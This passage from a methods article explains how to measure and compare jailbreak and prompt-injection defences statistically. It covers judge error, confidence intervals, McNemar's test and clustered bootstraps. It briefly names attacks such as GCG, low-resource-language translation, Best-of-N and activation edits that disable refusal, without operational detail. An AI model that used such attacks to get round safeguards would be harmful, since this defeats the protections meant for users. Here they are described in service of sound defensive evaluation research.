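If the judge had the same error rates for both defences, the observed gap would equal the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity − false positive rate). The judge would then shrink the gap but keep its direction, as long as it flagged unsafe outputs more often than safe ones. But error rates can depend on the defence. Beyer and colleagues cite a study in which judges wrongly flagged more outputs from models with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to switch to meaningless text when the content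 becomes unsafe.

### How accurate current judges are

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 responses from the validation set of HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took their majority vote as correct. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, which was trained for this task. The others were small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. The last column follows from Gao's figures, which imply that people labelled 45% of the responses harmful.

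| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same responses would give an ASR anywhere from 3% to 53%. Gao did not tune the prompts for the general-purpose models, and stronger models would probably do better.

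Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This removes the false positives but does not restore the successes the judge missed, so the result is the true ASR multiplied by the judge's sensitivity. The result is 44% for the HarmBench classifier, which is close to the human figure, and 8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Precision also changes with the ASR, which is a serious problem when comparing defences. On Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier had a false positive rate of about 16%. If its error rates stayed the same for a defence with a true ASR of 5%, it would report an ASR of 20%, and only a quarter of the flagged responses would be successful attacks. Correcting the reported ASR by multiplying it by the old precision of 83.5% would give 17%, more than three times the true value.

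*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much lower accuracy for the same HarmBench classifier than the 90% Gao measured. The study ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. It kept only the responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. It then tested four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. On plain requests without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right for 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model.

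Much of the difference may come from how the team chose the responses. They kept only those that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals, the responses any judge can recognise. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to difficult responses, not to all the output of an attack. The selection also excluded successful attacks that StrongREJECT missed. StrongREJECT's precision is unclear too, because the paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but labels them 78% and 22%, when those counts give 22% and 78%.

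The study still shows that judge error can inflate the ASR of attacks that make many attempts. If a case counts as broken as soon as the judge flags one response, every extra response is another chance for a false positive. At a false positive rate of 1%, a case with 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, had the highest ASR of the attacks before a correction for precision and the lowest after it. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

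Different judges can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran the GCG attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 520 requests each, then applied eight judges to the saved responses. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand.

| | ASR on Llama 2 | ASR on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
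| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

In published counts, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 real successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3, where most of those it missed were fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool had a false positive rate of about 2% on Llama 2 and 7% on Llama 3, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. These rates are close to those of the invented defences E and F.

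Large differences were much less sensitive to the choice of judge. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that edits the model's internal activations to disable refusal, and it scored at least 58 points higher than GCG under all eight judges. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.3 million responses from ten attacks and 25 models. Their ASRs differed by up to 25 points for particular attacks and 24 points for particular models, so even a fairly large gap between defences can depend on the judge.

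Sometimes judges disagree because they measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translates the answers back into English. They sent 50 requests to each of three models. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave an ASR of 96.0% (144 of 150). Their Qwen3 judge, which checks whether answers are specific and convincing, gave 2.7% (4 of 150). The attack ranked first of eight by keyword matching and last by the Qwen3 judge. The team read 50 of the final responses from the model Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which keyword matching counts as a success even though it provides no harmful help.

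Nguyen and colleagues did not check the Qwen3 judge against human labels, so 2.7% may not be the true rate. The Qwen3 judge was also not always the strictest. For the DeepInception attack, it counted 56 successes in 150, while a trained classifier counted none. Messing recommends treating the scoring method as a fixed choice and reporting how the result changes with other methods.

### A significant result that disappeared

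Beyer and colleagues show how judge error can affect a prominent comparison. OpenAI researchers had reported that their reasoning model o1 both gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests than earlier leading models. Beyer and colleagues compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two public datasets in the paper's main figure. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful requests, and XSTest has 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

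Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring pixels on that figure, and their estimates for o1 agree well with a table in the same paper. They then ran an unpaired z-test on each dataset. A third test used human labels for StrongREJECT from the original paper's appendix.

| Test | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 8.6 points | 0.004 |
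| StrongREJECT, human labels | 92% | 90% | 2 points | 0.38 |
| XSTest | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 4 points | 0.12 |

o1's advantage on harmful requests looks highly significant with the automated judge, but most of it disappears with human labels because the judge underestimated Sonnet's safety by 11.1 points and o1's by only 4.5. The gap on harmless requests was not significant to begin with. These public datasets alone therefore do not support a claim that o1 is better on both kinds of request, which would require both differences to be significant.

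The reanalysis has weaknesses. The pixel counts are approximate, and the unpaired test ignores that both models answered the same requests. On XSTest, a paired z-test would bring the p-value below 0.05 if about a dozen of the 18 requests that o1 wrongly refused were also among Sonnet's 28. The human result is less likely to become significant. Rates of 92% and 90% mean about 25 failures for o1 and 31 for Sonnet, and Sonnet would have to share nearly all of o1's failures for a paired test to find a significant difference. Beyer and colleagues stress that the original conclusion remains well supported, because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal datasets.

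### Correcting the judge with human labels

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the earlier equation for the true ASR:

true ASR = (observed ASR − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model judges. Researchers estimate the two error rates on a calibration set of responses with both human and judge labels. For defence F, the estimator gives (12.1 − 8)/(90 − 8) = 5%, which is the correct rate.

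A team might save labelling costs by calibrating the judge once and using the same error rates for every defence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can be worse than no correction. If the team used a false positive rate of 5% for both E and F, the corrected rates would be 1.6% and 8.4%. The false gap would grow from 5.7 to 6.7 points because the formula divides any remaining error by (sensitivity − false positive rate), and the smaller that difference is, the more the error grows. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, shared calibration produced a confident estimate that the weaker of two models was better.

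Separate calibration avoids this error but can be very imprecise. If the true ASR is 5%, 200 labelled responses will include only about ten real successes, which is too few to estimate sensitivity well.

Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. It uses the human labels to estimate the judge's average error, so it needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and false positive rate. For defence F it could work like this:

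1. The judge scores 1,200 runs, each on a different case.
2. Researchers choose 200 of these at random. People label them without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which defence produced them.
3. In this sample, people find an ASR of 5.0%, while the judge reports 12.0%. The judge is therefore about 7.0 points too high.
4. On the other 1,000 runs, the judge reports 12.1%. Subtracting 7.0 gives an estimate of 5.1%.
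5. The variance of the estimate is the variance of the judge's labels divided by 1,000, plus the variance of (human label − judge label) divided by 200. The standard error is the square root of this sum, about 2.2 points.

The 200 human labels on their own would have given a standard error of 1.5 points, so using the judge has made the estimate less precise. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

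estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on other runs − judge's rate in sample)

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the variance. For F, λ is about 0.3, which lowers the standard error to 1.3 points. For E, where the judge is more accurate, λ is about 0.6 and the standard error is 1.1 points. If people also find 5% in E's sample, the estimated gap between the defences is close to zero, with a 95% interval of about 3.4 points on either side. The correction removes the false difference, but this comparison could easily miss a real difference of 2 or 3 points. Labelling both defences' responses on the same cases and applying the correction to the difference within each case can narrow the interval.

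How much the judge helps depends on how closely its labels follow the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests measuring this by the squared correlation between the two. By his rule of thumb, a judge is worth using from about 0.4 upwards and too poor to use below 0.2. The squared correlation is about 0.6 for E and 0.3 for F. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels.

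The correction is needed even when the judges agree well with people. Arawjo had six models grade 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. Compared with a sample of human grades, the panel had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial". The raw panel scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but human grades for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). Arawjo then repeated the corrected test with 300 random samples of human grades, and the difference was significant in 5% of them, about the false-positive rate the test allows.

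The responses that people label have to be a random sample. If people label only the responses that the judge flagged, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they can find false positives but not the successes that the judge missed. Researchers can sample flagged responses at a higher rate, which is useful when successes are rare, but they then need to weight the labels to correct for this.

The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct. People may disagree about whether dangerous instructions that would not work count as a successful attack, and Wan and colleagues note that an annotator may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. Two teams with different labelling rules can therefore correct the same judge properly and still report different ASRs.

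Each new defence needs its own labels, since it may change the kind of response the judge scores. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to reveal a judge that fails badly. But if the judge's false positive rates were 2% for one defence and 8% for another, as with E and F, a comparison using 100 labels per defence would detect the difference only about half the time.

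## Testing two defences on one benchmark

The simplest comparison involves two defences, one benchmark and one run per case. If the judge's labels are correct, or researchers have corrected them by a method such as prediction-powered inference, the remaining question is how much the results could differ on other cases of the same kind.

### An interval for one rate

The usual 95% interval, called the Wald interval or the normal approximation, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of r, the observed rate in n cases. It assumes that observed rates follow a bell curve around the true rate, and it uses r to estimate that curve's width. The bell curve assumption comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve.

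The approximation fails when attacks rarely succeed, as they should against a good defence. If a defence stops all 100 attacks, r is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This would mean that 100 cases had proved the defence never fails. If three of the 100 attacks succeed, the interval starts at −0.3%, which is impossible.

These errors are common when the ASR is low. A defence with a true ASR of 2% has a 13% chance of stopping all 100 attacks, since 0.98^100 = 0.13. The interval then misses the true rate, so it can contain that rate at most 87% of the time.

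The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards from possible true rates. For each candidate rate p, it calculates the standard error from p instead of from the observed rate, and keeps p if

|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With no successes in 100 cases, this reduces to p ≤ 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. It includes every true ASR p that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result as low as the observed one or lower, and at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high or higher. When no attacks succeed, only the first condition matters. The chance of stopping all 100 attacks is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 2.5% at p = 3.6%, so a perfect score on 100 cases is compatible with a true ASR of up to 3.6%.

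| Successes in 100 cases | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 8 | 2.7% to 13.3% | 4.1% to 15.0% | 3.5% to 15.2% |
| 20 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 12.7% to 29.2% |

When a defence stops every attack, the limit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases. It is 7.1% for 50 cases and 0.7% for 500. A limit below 1% requires a perfect score on at least 368 cases.

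Clopper–Pearson intervals guarantee at least 95% coverage, but their coverage is usually higher, which makes them wider than necessary. Arawjo compared methods in simulations with true rates from 2% to 98% and samples of up to 100 cases. Clopper–Pearson intervals covered the true rate 97.6% of the time on average, Wilson intervals 95.3% and the normal approximation 82.6%. Clopper–Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals. Wilson is a sensible default, while Clopper–Pearson suits a safety claim that needs a guaranteed limit.

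Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the coverage of the normal-approximation interval is erratic. They concluded that common textbook rules for the minimum sample size at which the approximation is safe "cannot be trusted". For small samples, they recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which is a similar Bayesian method.

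All of these intervals assume independent cases. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), a filter that looks for statistically unusual text detected none of the fluent jailbreaks in 3,000 records. The records came from only 100 prompts, and a filter usually gives the same answer when it scores the same prompt again. Treating the records as independent would put the upper limit on the filter's true detection rate at about 0.12%, while counting each prompt once puts it at 3.6%. Related records need other methods, such as resampling whole prompts with all their records.

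### McNemar's test

Now suppose that researchers test two defences, G and H, on the same 100 harmful requests. Attacks succeed in 8 cases against G and 3 against H. The four possible outcomes occur this often:

| | Attack works against H | Attack fails against H |
|---|---|---|
| Attack works against G | 1 | 7 |
| Attack fails against G | 2 | 90 |

Write a for the number of cases where the attack works against both defences, b for those where it works only against G, and c for those where it works only against H. The two ASRs are (a + b)/n and (a + c)/n, so the difference between them is

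(b − c)/n = (7 − 2)/100 = 5 points

Only the nine cases that broke exactly one defence affect which defence looks better. The case that broke both cancels out, and the 90 cases that broke neither add nothing to the sum.

If G and H have the same true ASR, a disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The nine disagreements then behave like nine tosses of a fair coin, and McNemar's test calculates how often such tosses would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 2. Nine tosses have 2^9 = 512 equally likely sequences. Of these, 1 has no heads, 9 have one and 36 have two, which makes 46. Doubling to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives

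exact p = 2 × 46/512 = 0.18

The data therefore do not show that H is better, even though its ASR is less than half of G's.

The exact test is stricter than its 5% threshold suggests, because a small number of disagreements allows only a few possible p-values. With eight disagreements, for example, a 7–1 split gives p = 0.07 and an 8–0 split gives p = 0.008. Only an 8–0 split is significant, so equally good defences would produce a false positive 0.8% of the time instead of 5%.

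The mid-p version compensates by counting only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. For G and H, this means subtracting the probability of exactly two heads:

mid-p = 0.180 − 36/512 = 0.11

With eight disagreements, a 7–1 split now has a mid-p of 0.04, so it counts as significant. This raises the false-positive rate to 7% in samples with exactly eight disagreements. But the number of disagreements varies between samples, and the test is stricter at other numbers, which can bring the overall rate back down.

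Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake checked this in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) by calculating the false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. They also tested the large-sample version of McNemar's test, which compares (b − c)/√(b + c) with a bell curve.

| Version of McNemar's test | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% |
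| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Large-sample | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5%, while the large-sample version's did so slightly in 29% of scenarios. The mid-p test also needs fewer cases than the exact test. It needed 43 pairs on average to detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, compared with 49 for the exact test. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact test. The choice of version can matter in larger samples too. When they re-analysed a study of 161 cancer patients, the exact test gave a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p test gave 0.035.

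A significant result also requires at least five disagreements. Even if all the disagreements favour the same defence, four give a mid-p of 0.06 and five give 0.03. (The exact test requires six.) So if attacks on an existing defence succeed in only four cases of a benchmark, no new defence can be significantly better on that benchmark, even if it stops every attack. Extra cases help only if they produce more disagreements. If G and H had faced 1,000 requests and still disagreed 7 to 2, the p-values would be the same.

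Each case can appear in the table only once. Zhang and colleagues' task-tampering benchmark has about 16 attacked runs per case, so treating every run as a separate pair would make the p-value too small.

### An interval for the difference

McNemar's test only tests whether the two defences are equally good. Supporting a claim that H lowers ASR by at least 5 points requires a confidence interval for the difference.

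For each case, the difference is 1 if the attack works only against G, −1 if it works only against H, and 0 otherwise. The normal approximation uses the average and variance of these values, so it fails in the same way as for a single rate. If both defences stop every attack, the approximation gives a difference of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, fix this by adding one imaginary disagreement in each direction. The code in contingencytables' *The Wald confidence interval for the difference between paired probabilities* (2024) follows these steps:

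1. Calculate b* = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and c* = (c + 1)/(n + 2). For G and H these are 8/102 = 7.8% and 3/102 = 2.9%.
2. Subtract to get the adjusted difference, b* − c* = 4.9 points.
3. Calculate the standard error, √[(b* + c* − (b* − c*)²)/(n + 2)] = 3.2 points.
4. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives −1.4 to 11.2 points.

H could therefore be slightly worse than G or as much as 11 points better. If both defences had stopped all 100 attacks, the interval would have been −2.7 to 2.7 points.

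Defences A and B from the invented grid disagreed on 10 cases, and B did better on 9 of them. The Bonett–Price interval for the difference is 1.4 to 14.3 points, slightly wider than the normal approximation's 2.0 to 14.0. The mid-p value is 0.01, so B's advantage remains significant.

### When a paper reports only the totals

Published papers often give the two ASRs without saying which cases each defence failed on. A reader can still work out the possible results, because the totals limit how much the failures can overlap. If 8 attacks succeed against G and 3 against H, at most 3 can have succeeded against both.

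| Successes against both | Only against G | Only against H | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The exact test could not have given a significant result, however much the successful attacks on G and H overlapped. The mid-p test could have given one only if every attack that beat H also beat G. Even then, the Bonett–Price interval would just include zero, running from −0.1 to 9.9 points. The test and the interval use different approximations, so they can disagree near the significance threshold, and researchers should decide beforehand which one they will use to judge the claim.

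If authors published all four counts in the two-by-two table, readers could see the overlap and run any of these tests themselves. This would add one line per comparison.

### How large a difference a benchmark can detect

Researchers can estimate what a benchmark is able to show before they run anything. In an unpaired test, a gap between two ASRs is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds about

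1.96 × √(2r(1 − r)/n)

where r is the average of the two rates and n is the number of cases per defence. The table gives this threshold, and the true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time, in percentage points.

| Cases per defence | Smallest significant gap, rates near 10% | True difference for 80% power, rates near 10% | Smallest significant gap, rates near 50% | True difference for 80% power, rates near 50% |
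|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.8 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| 200 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 6.3 |

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many cases. The figures for 50 cases at low rates are rough, because a 16.8-point difference around an average of 10% would mean rates of about 18% and 2%, where the normal approximation is poor.

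Power of 80% requires a true difference about 1.4 times the smallest significant gap. Suppose the true difference is 8.3 points, the threshold for 100 cases at low rates. Random variation will push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time, so the power is about 50%. For 80% of observed gaps to exceed the threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. It must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which is 1.43 times the threshold of 1.96.

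Low power also makes the significant results misleading. If the true difference is 4 points and each defence is tested on 100 cases, with rates near 10%, an unpaired test will detect the difference only about 15% of the time. When it does, the observed gap will be at least 8.3 points, more than twice the true difference. A paper that highlights only its significant gains will therefore tend to exaggerate them.

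For a paired test, the threshold depends on d, the share of cases where the defences disagree:

1.96 × √(d/n)

A and B disagreed in 10 of 100 cases, so the paired threshold is about 6.2 points, compared with 10.2 for an unpaired test. Pairing lowers the threshold for G and H much less, from 6.3 points to 5.9, because they share only one failure. Pairing may therefore help little when comparing two strong defences that fail for unrelated reasons.

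Miller gives a formula for the number of cases a paired comparison needs. For 80% power at the 0.05 level, it is

n = 7.85 × V/δ²

where δ is the true difference, V is the variance of the difference within each case, and 7.85 is 2.80 squared. With one run per case, V = d − δ². If the true rates for G and H matched the observed ones, V would be 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875 and the comparison would need about 275 cases. With only 100, the mid-p test would detect the difference about 36% of the time.

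Repeated runs can reduce V when a benchmark has a fixed number of cases. In Miller's example with 198 questions, which assumes a lot of random variation between runs, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. With repeated runs, each case has a success rate instead of a yes-or-no outcome, so researchers need to test the average per-case difference between the two defences' success rates instead of using McNemar's test.

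### The case for Bayesian intervals

Miller recommends the normal approximation for language-model benchmarks, mainly those with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that this is poor advice for the small, specialised benchmarks that researchers increasingly use. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, they found that some confidence intervals based on this approximation shrank to a single point or extended beyond 100%.

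They also ran simulations with known true rates. For a single model, they drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100% and generated 200 datasets from each, ranging from 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, a 95% interval from the normal approximation covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% coverage even in much smaller samples.

A Bayesian interval combines the test results with a prior, which is a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With no successes in 100 cases, the interval's upper limit is 3.6%, almost the same as Clopper–Pearson's.

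The paired version uses a model in which the two systems' results on the same question can be correlated. A computer draws 10,000 combinations of true rates and correlation from the prior, then gives more weight to those that make the observed results more likely. The weighted draws give both an interval for the difference and the probability that one system is better. In the paired simulations, these intervals had close to the intended coverage, while those from the normal approximation and the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, fell well short in small samples.

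Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of questions. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many are enough, and that the alternatives need almost no compute compared with running the model. This argument is persuasive for defences, because their low ASRs make the approximation worse than it is on average across all rates.

Bowyer and colleagues' evidence that Bayesian intervals are the best replacement is weaker. Their main simulations drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior, which gives Bayesian intervals the right average coverage by construction. They also tested mismatched distributions, and found that Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal approximation and often better. But the paired comparison mainly showed that the Bayesian method beats two weak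 alternatives, and did not establish how it compares with an adjusted interval such as Bonett–Price.

### The evalstats simulations

Arawjo tested that directly in September 2026, to choose the default methods for evalstats, a Python package that analyses AI evaluation results. The simulations of paired yes-or-no data compared 14 kinds of interval on samples of up to 100 cases. They varied four things:

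- the true success rate, from 2% to 98%
- how strongly repeated results on the same case agreed
- the size of the true difference, which was zero, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations (at rates near 10%, the last two are about 6 and 12 points)
- how one-sided the disagreements were, including scenarios where nearly all of them favoured one system

The one-sided scenarios are especially relevant to defences, because a strong defence may stop nearly everything a weak one stops, and more. Arawjo simulated 300 datasets for each combination of settings. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the result on the full benchmark as the truth.

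The table shows some of the results on simulated data. A false positive here is an interval that excludes zero when there is no true difference.

| Interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width, in points | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 | 1.2% | 20.4% |
| Bayesian paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 91.0% | 27.4 | 1.6% | 22.9% |
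| Basic bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 18.6 | 2.3% | 25.6% |

Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval because its coverage stayed above 90% in every scenario and it is very fast to compute. A version of the May–Johnson interval was much narrower, at 21.4 points, but its coverage fell to 80% in one scenario.

Bonett–Price has only a small advantage over the Bayesian method. Its lowest coverage was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method, but with 300 datasets per scenario that gap is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. Bonett–Price also produced fewer false positives, but both methods were well below the permitted 5%, and the Bayesian intervals detected more real differences. The strongest reasons to choose Bonett–Price are that anyone can check it by hand and that it needs no prior or random draws.

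The Bayesian method may also get worse as samples grow. In a separate comparison of tests, the false-positive rate of a Bayesian test for yes-or-no data rose from 2.1% with 20 cases to 9.4% with 100. Arawjo reports that the paired method of Bowyer and colleagues deteriorates beyond about 125 cases. A likely reason is that the method uses a fixed 10,000 draws from the prior. A larger dataset rules out more of these draws, leaving fewer to estimate the range of plausible values. If so, the problem is in the computation, and a better sampling method could fix it.

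The bootstrap has poor coverage because resampling can only repeat what is already in the data. If no case in a small sample favours one of the defences, no resample will contain one either. On real benchmark results, which were less extreme than some of the simulated scenarios, the basic bootstrap's intervals contained the true value 83.0% of the time with 15 cases and 95.5% with 100. The warning therefore applies most to very small samples and one-sided disagreements.

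For p-values, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, as Fagerland and colleagues do. On the simulated data, the mid-p version had 33.2% power, compared with 28.4% for the exact version. Its average false-positive rate was 1.9%. A paired t-test had slightly more power, 36.9%, with a false-positive rate of 2.8%.

The mid-p test had a false-positive rate of 7.7% in its worst scenario, whereas Fagerland and colleagues found a maximum of 4.95%. Much of the gap is probably noise from using only 300 datasets per scenario. The exact test's true rate cannot exceed 5%, but its highest estimated rate was 5.3% in the simulations and 6.3% on the real benchmark data. Fagerland and colleagues calculated their rates from every possible outcome instead of simulating them, so their maximum does not have this noise, but they tested different scenarios.

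## Resampling tests for results that share cases

McNemar's test allows only one outcome per case for each defence. Zhang and colleagues have 7,165 attacked runs for each defence from 90 cases, or about 80 runs per case across the five models. Keeping one run per case to use the test would discard nearly all of the data. Resampling methods keep every run and treat the whole case as the unit of resampling.

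### The design effect

With no defence, attacks succeeded in 1,221 of the 7,165 runs, an ASR of 17.0%. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.17 × 0.83/7,165), or 0.44 points, and the 95% interval would extend about 0.9 points on either side. Zhang and colleagues resampled cases instead and got an interval from 13.3% to 21.1%, about 3.9 points on either side.

The intervals differ because runs on the same case tend to succeed or fail together, so the eightieth run on a case adds much less information than the first.

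The design effect is the factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance. Variance grows with the square of the interval's width, so here it is

(3.9/0.87)² ≈ 20

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. For this benchmark it is 7,165/20, or about 360.

If every case has m runs and any two runs on the same case have correlation ρ, then

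design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m near 80 and a design effect of 20, ρ is about 0.24. This correlation is modest, but the formula multiplies it by 79. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of cases divided by ρ, which is about 370 here, so thousands of extra attacks on the same 90 cases would add the equivalent of about ten independent runs. Halving the width of the interval would take about 360 cases.

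Miller found design effects of very different sizes in three capability benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | True standard error ÷ standard error assuming independence | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages of text | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages of text | 1.10 | 1.2 |

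*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. On the task-tampering benchmark, treating the runs as independent would make the standard error 78% too small.

A formula can correct for clustering without any resampling. The version Miller recommends is, in effect,

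SE = (1/n) × √(sum over cases of (sum of deviations within the case)²)

where n is the number of runs and a deviation is a run's outcome, 1 or 0, minus the overall ASR. In a case where most attacks succeed, the deviations are mostly positive and add up before the formula squares them. If successes and failures within a case were unrelated, the deviations would largely cancel. For a paired comparison, the same formula works on the differences between two defences. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. It becomes convenient for a benchmark like this one, where cases have different numbers of attacks and the headline figure is an average over five models.

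### The case bootstrap

The case bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with a different set of cases. Nobody can draw fresh cases from the wider population at will, so the method draws from the sample instead. Zhang and colleagues' version works like this:

1. Group the results by case, keeping together every attack, model and defence.
2. Draw 90 cases at random with replacement. Some cases appear two or more times, and on average about a third do not appear at all.
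3. Compute the ASR for each model from the drawn cases, counting a case twice if it was drawn twice. Average the five rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 averages.
5. Sort the averages and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

The method assumes that the cases are drawn independently from the population the claim is about, and that there are enough of them to represent it. It makes no assumption about how runs within a case are related, because all runs from a case are resampled together.

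Researchers also need to decide how much weight to give each case. In the procedure above, a case with 19 attacks has more influence than one with 13. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office agents, first averages the repeated runs of each task and then resamples those averages, so every task counts equally. Both choices are valid, but they estimate different quantities if cases with more attacks are easier or harder to break.

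### Pairing the draws

To compare two defences, researchers compute both ASRs from the same cases in each draw and subtract one from the other. If a draw contains many easy cases, both rates rise and the difference changes little. Zhang and colleagues used the same 10,000 draws for every defence, so their differences are paired.

In the table below, the margin is half the width of the 95% interval for the change. The unpaired margin is what a reader would calculate from the two separate ASR intervals.

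| Defence | ASR (95% interval) | Change from no defence, in points | Unpaired margin | Paired margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% (13.3 to 21.1) | | | |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% (12.0 to 19.4) | −1.4 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Sandwich | 10.4% (7.2 to 13.9) | −6.6 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| DRIFT-iso | 6.6% (4.8 to 8.5) | −10.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| DRIFT-full | 7.0% (4.9 to 9.4) | −10.1 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Progent | 15.4% (11.5 to 19.6) | −1.6 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
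| CaMeL | 1.3% (0.5 to 2.1) | −15.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| ARGUS | 9.8% (6.8 to 13.0) | −7.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

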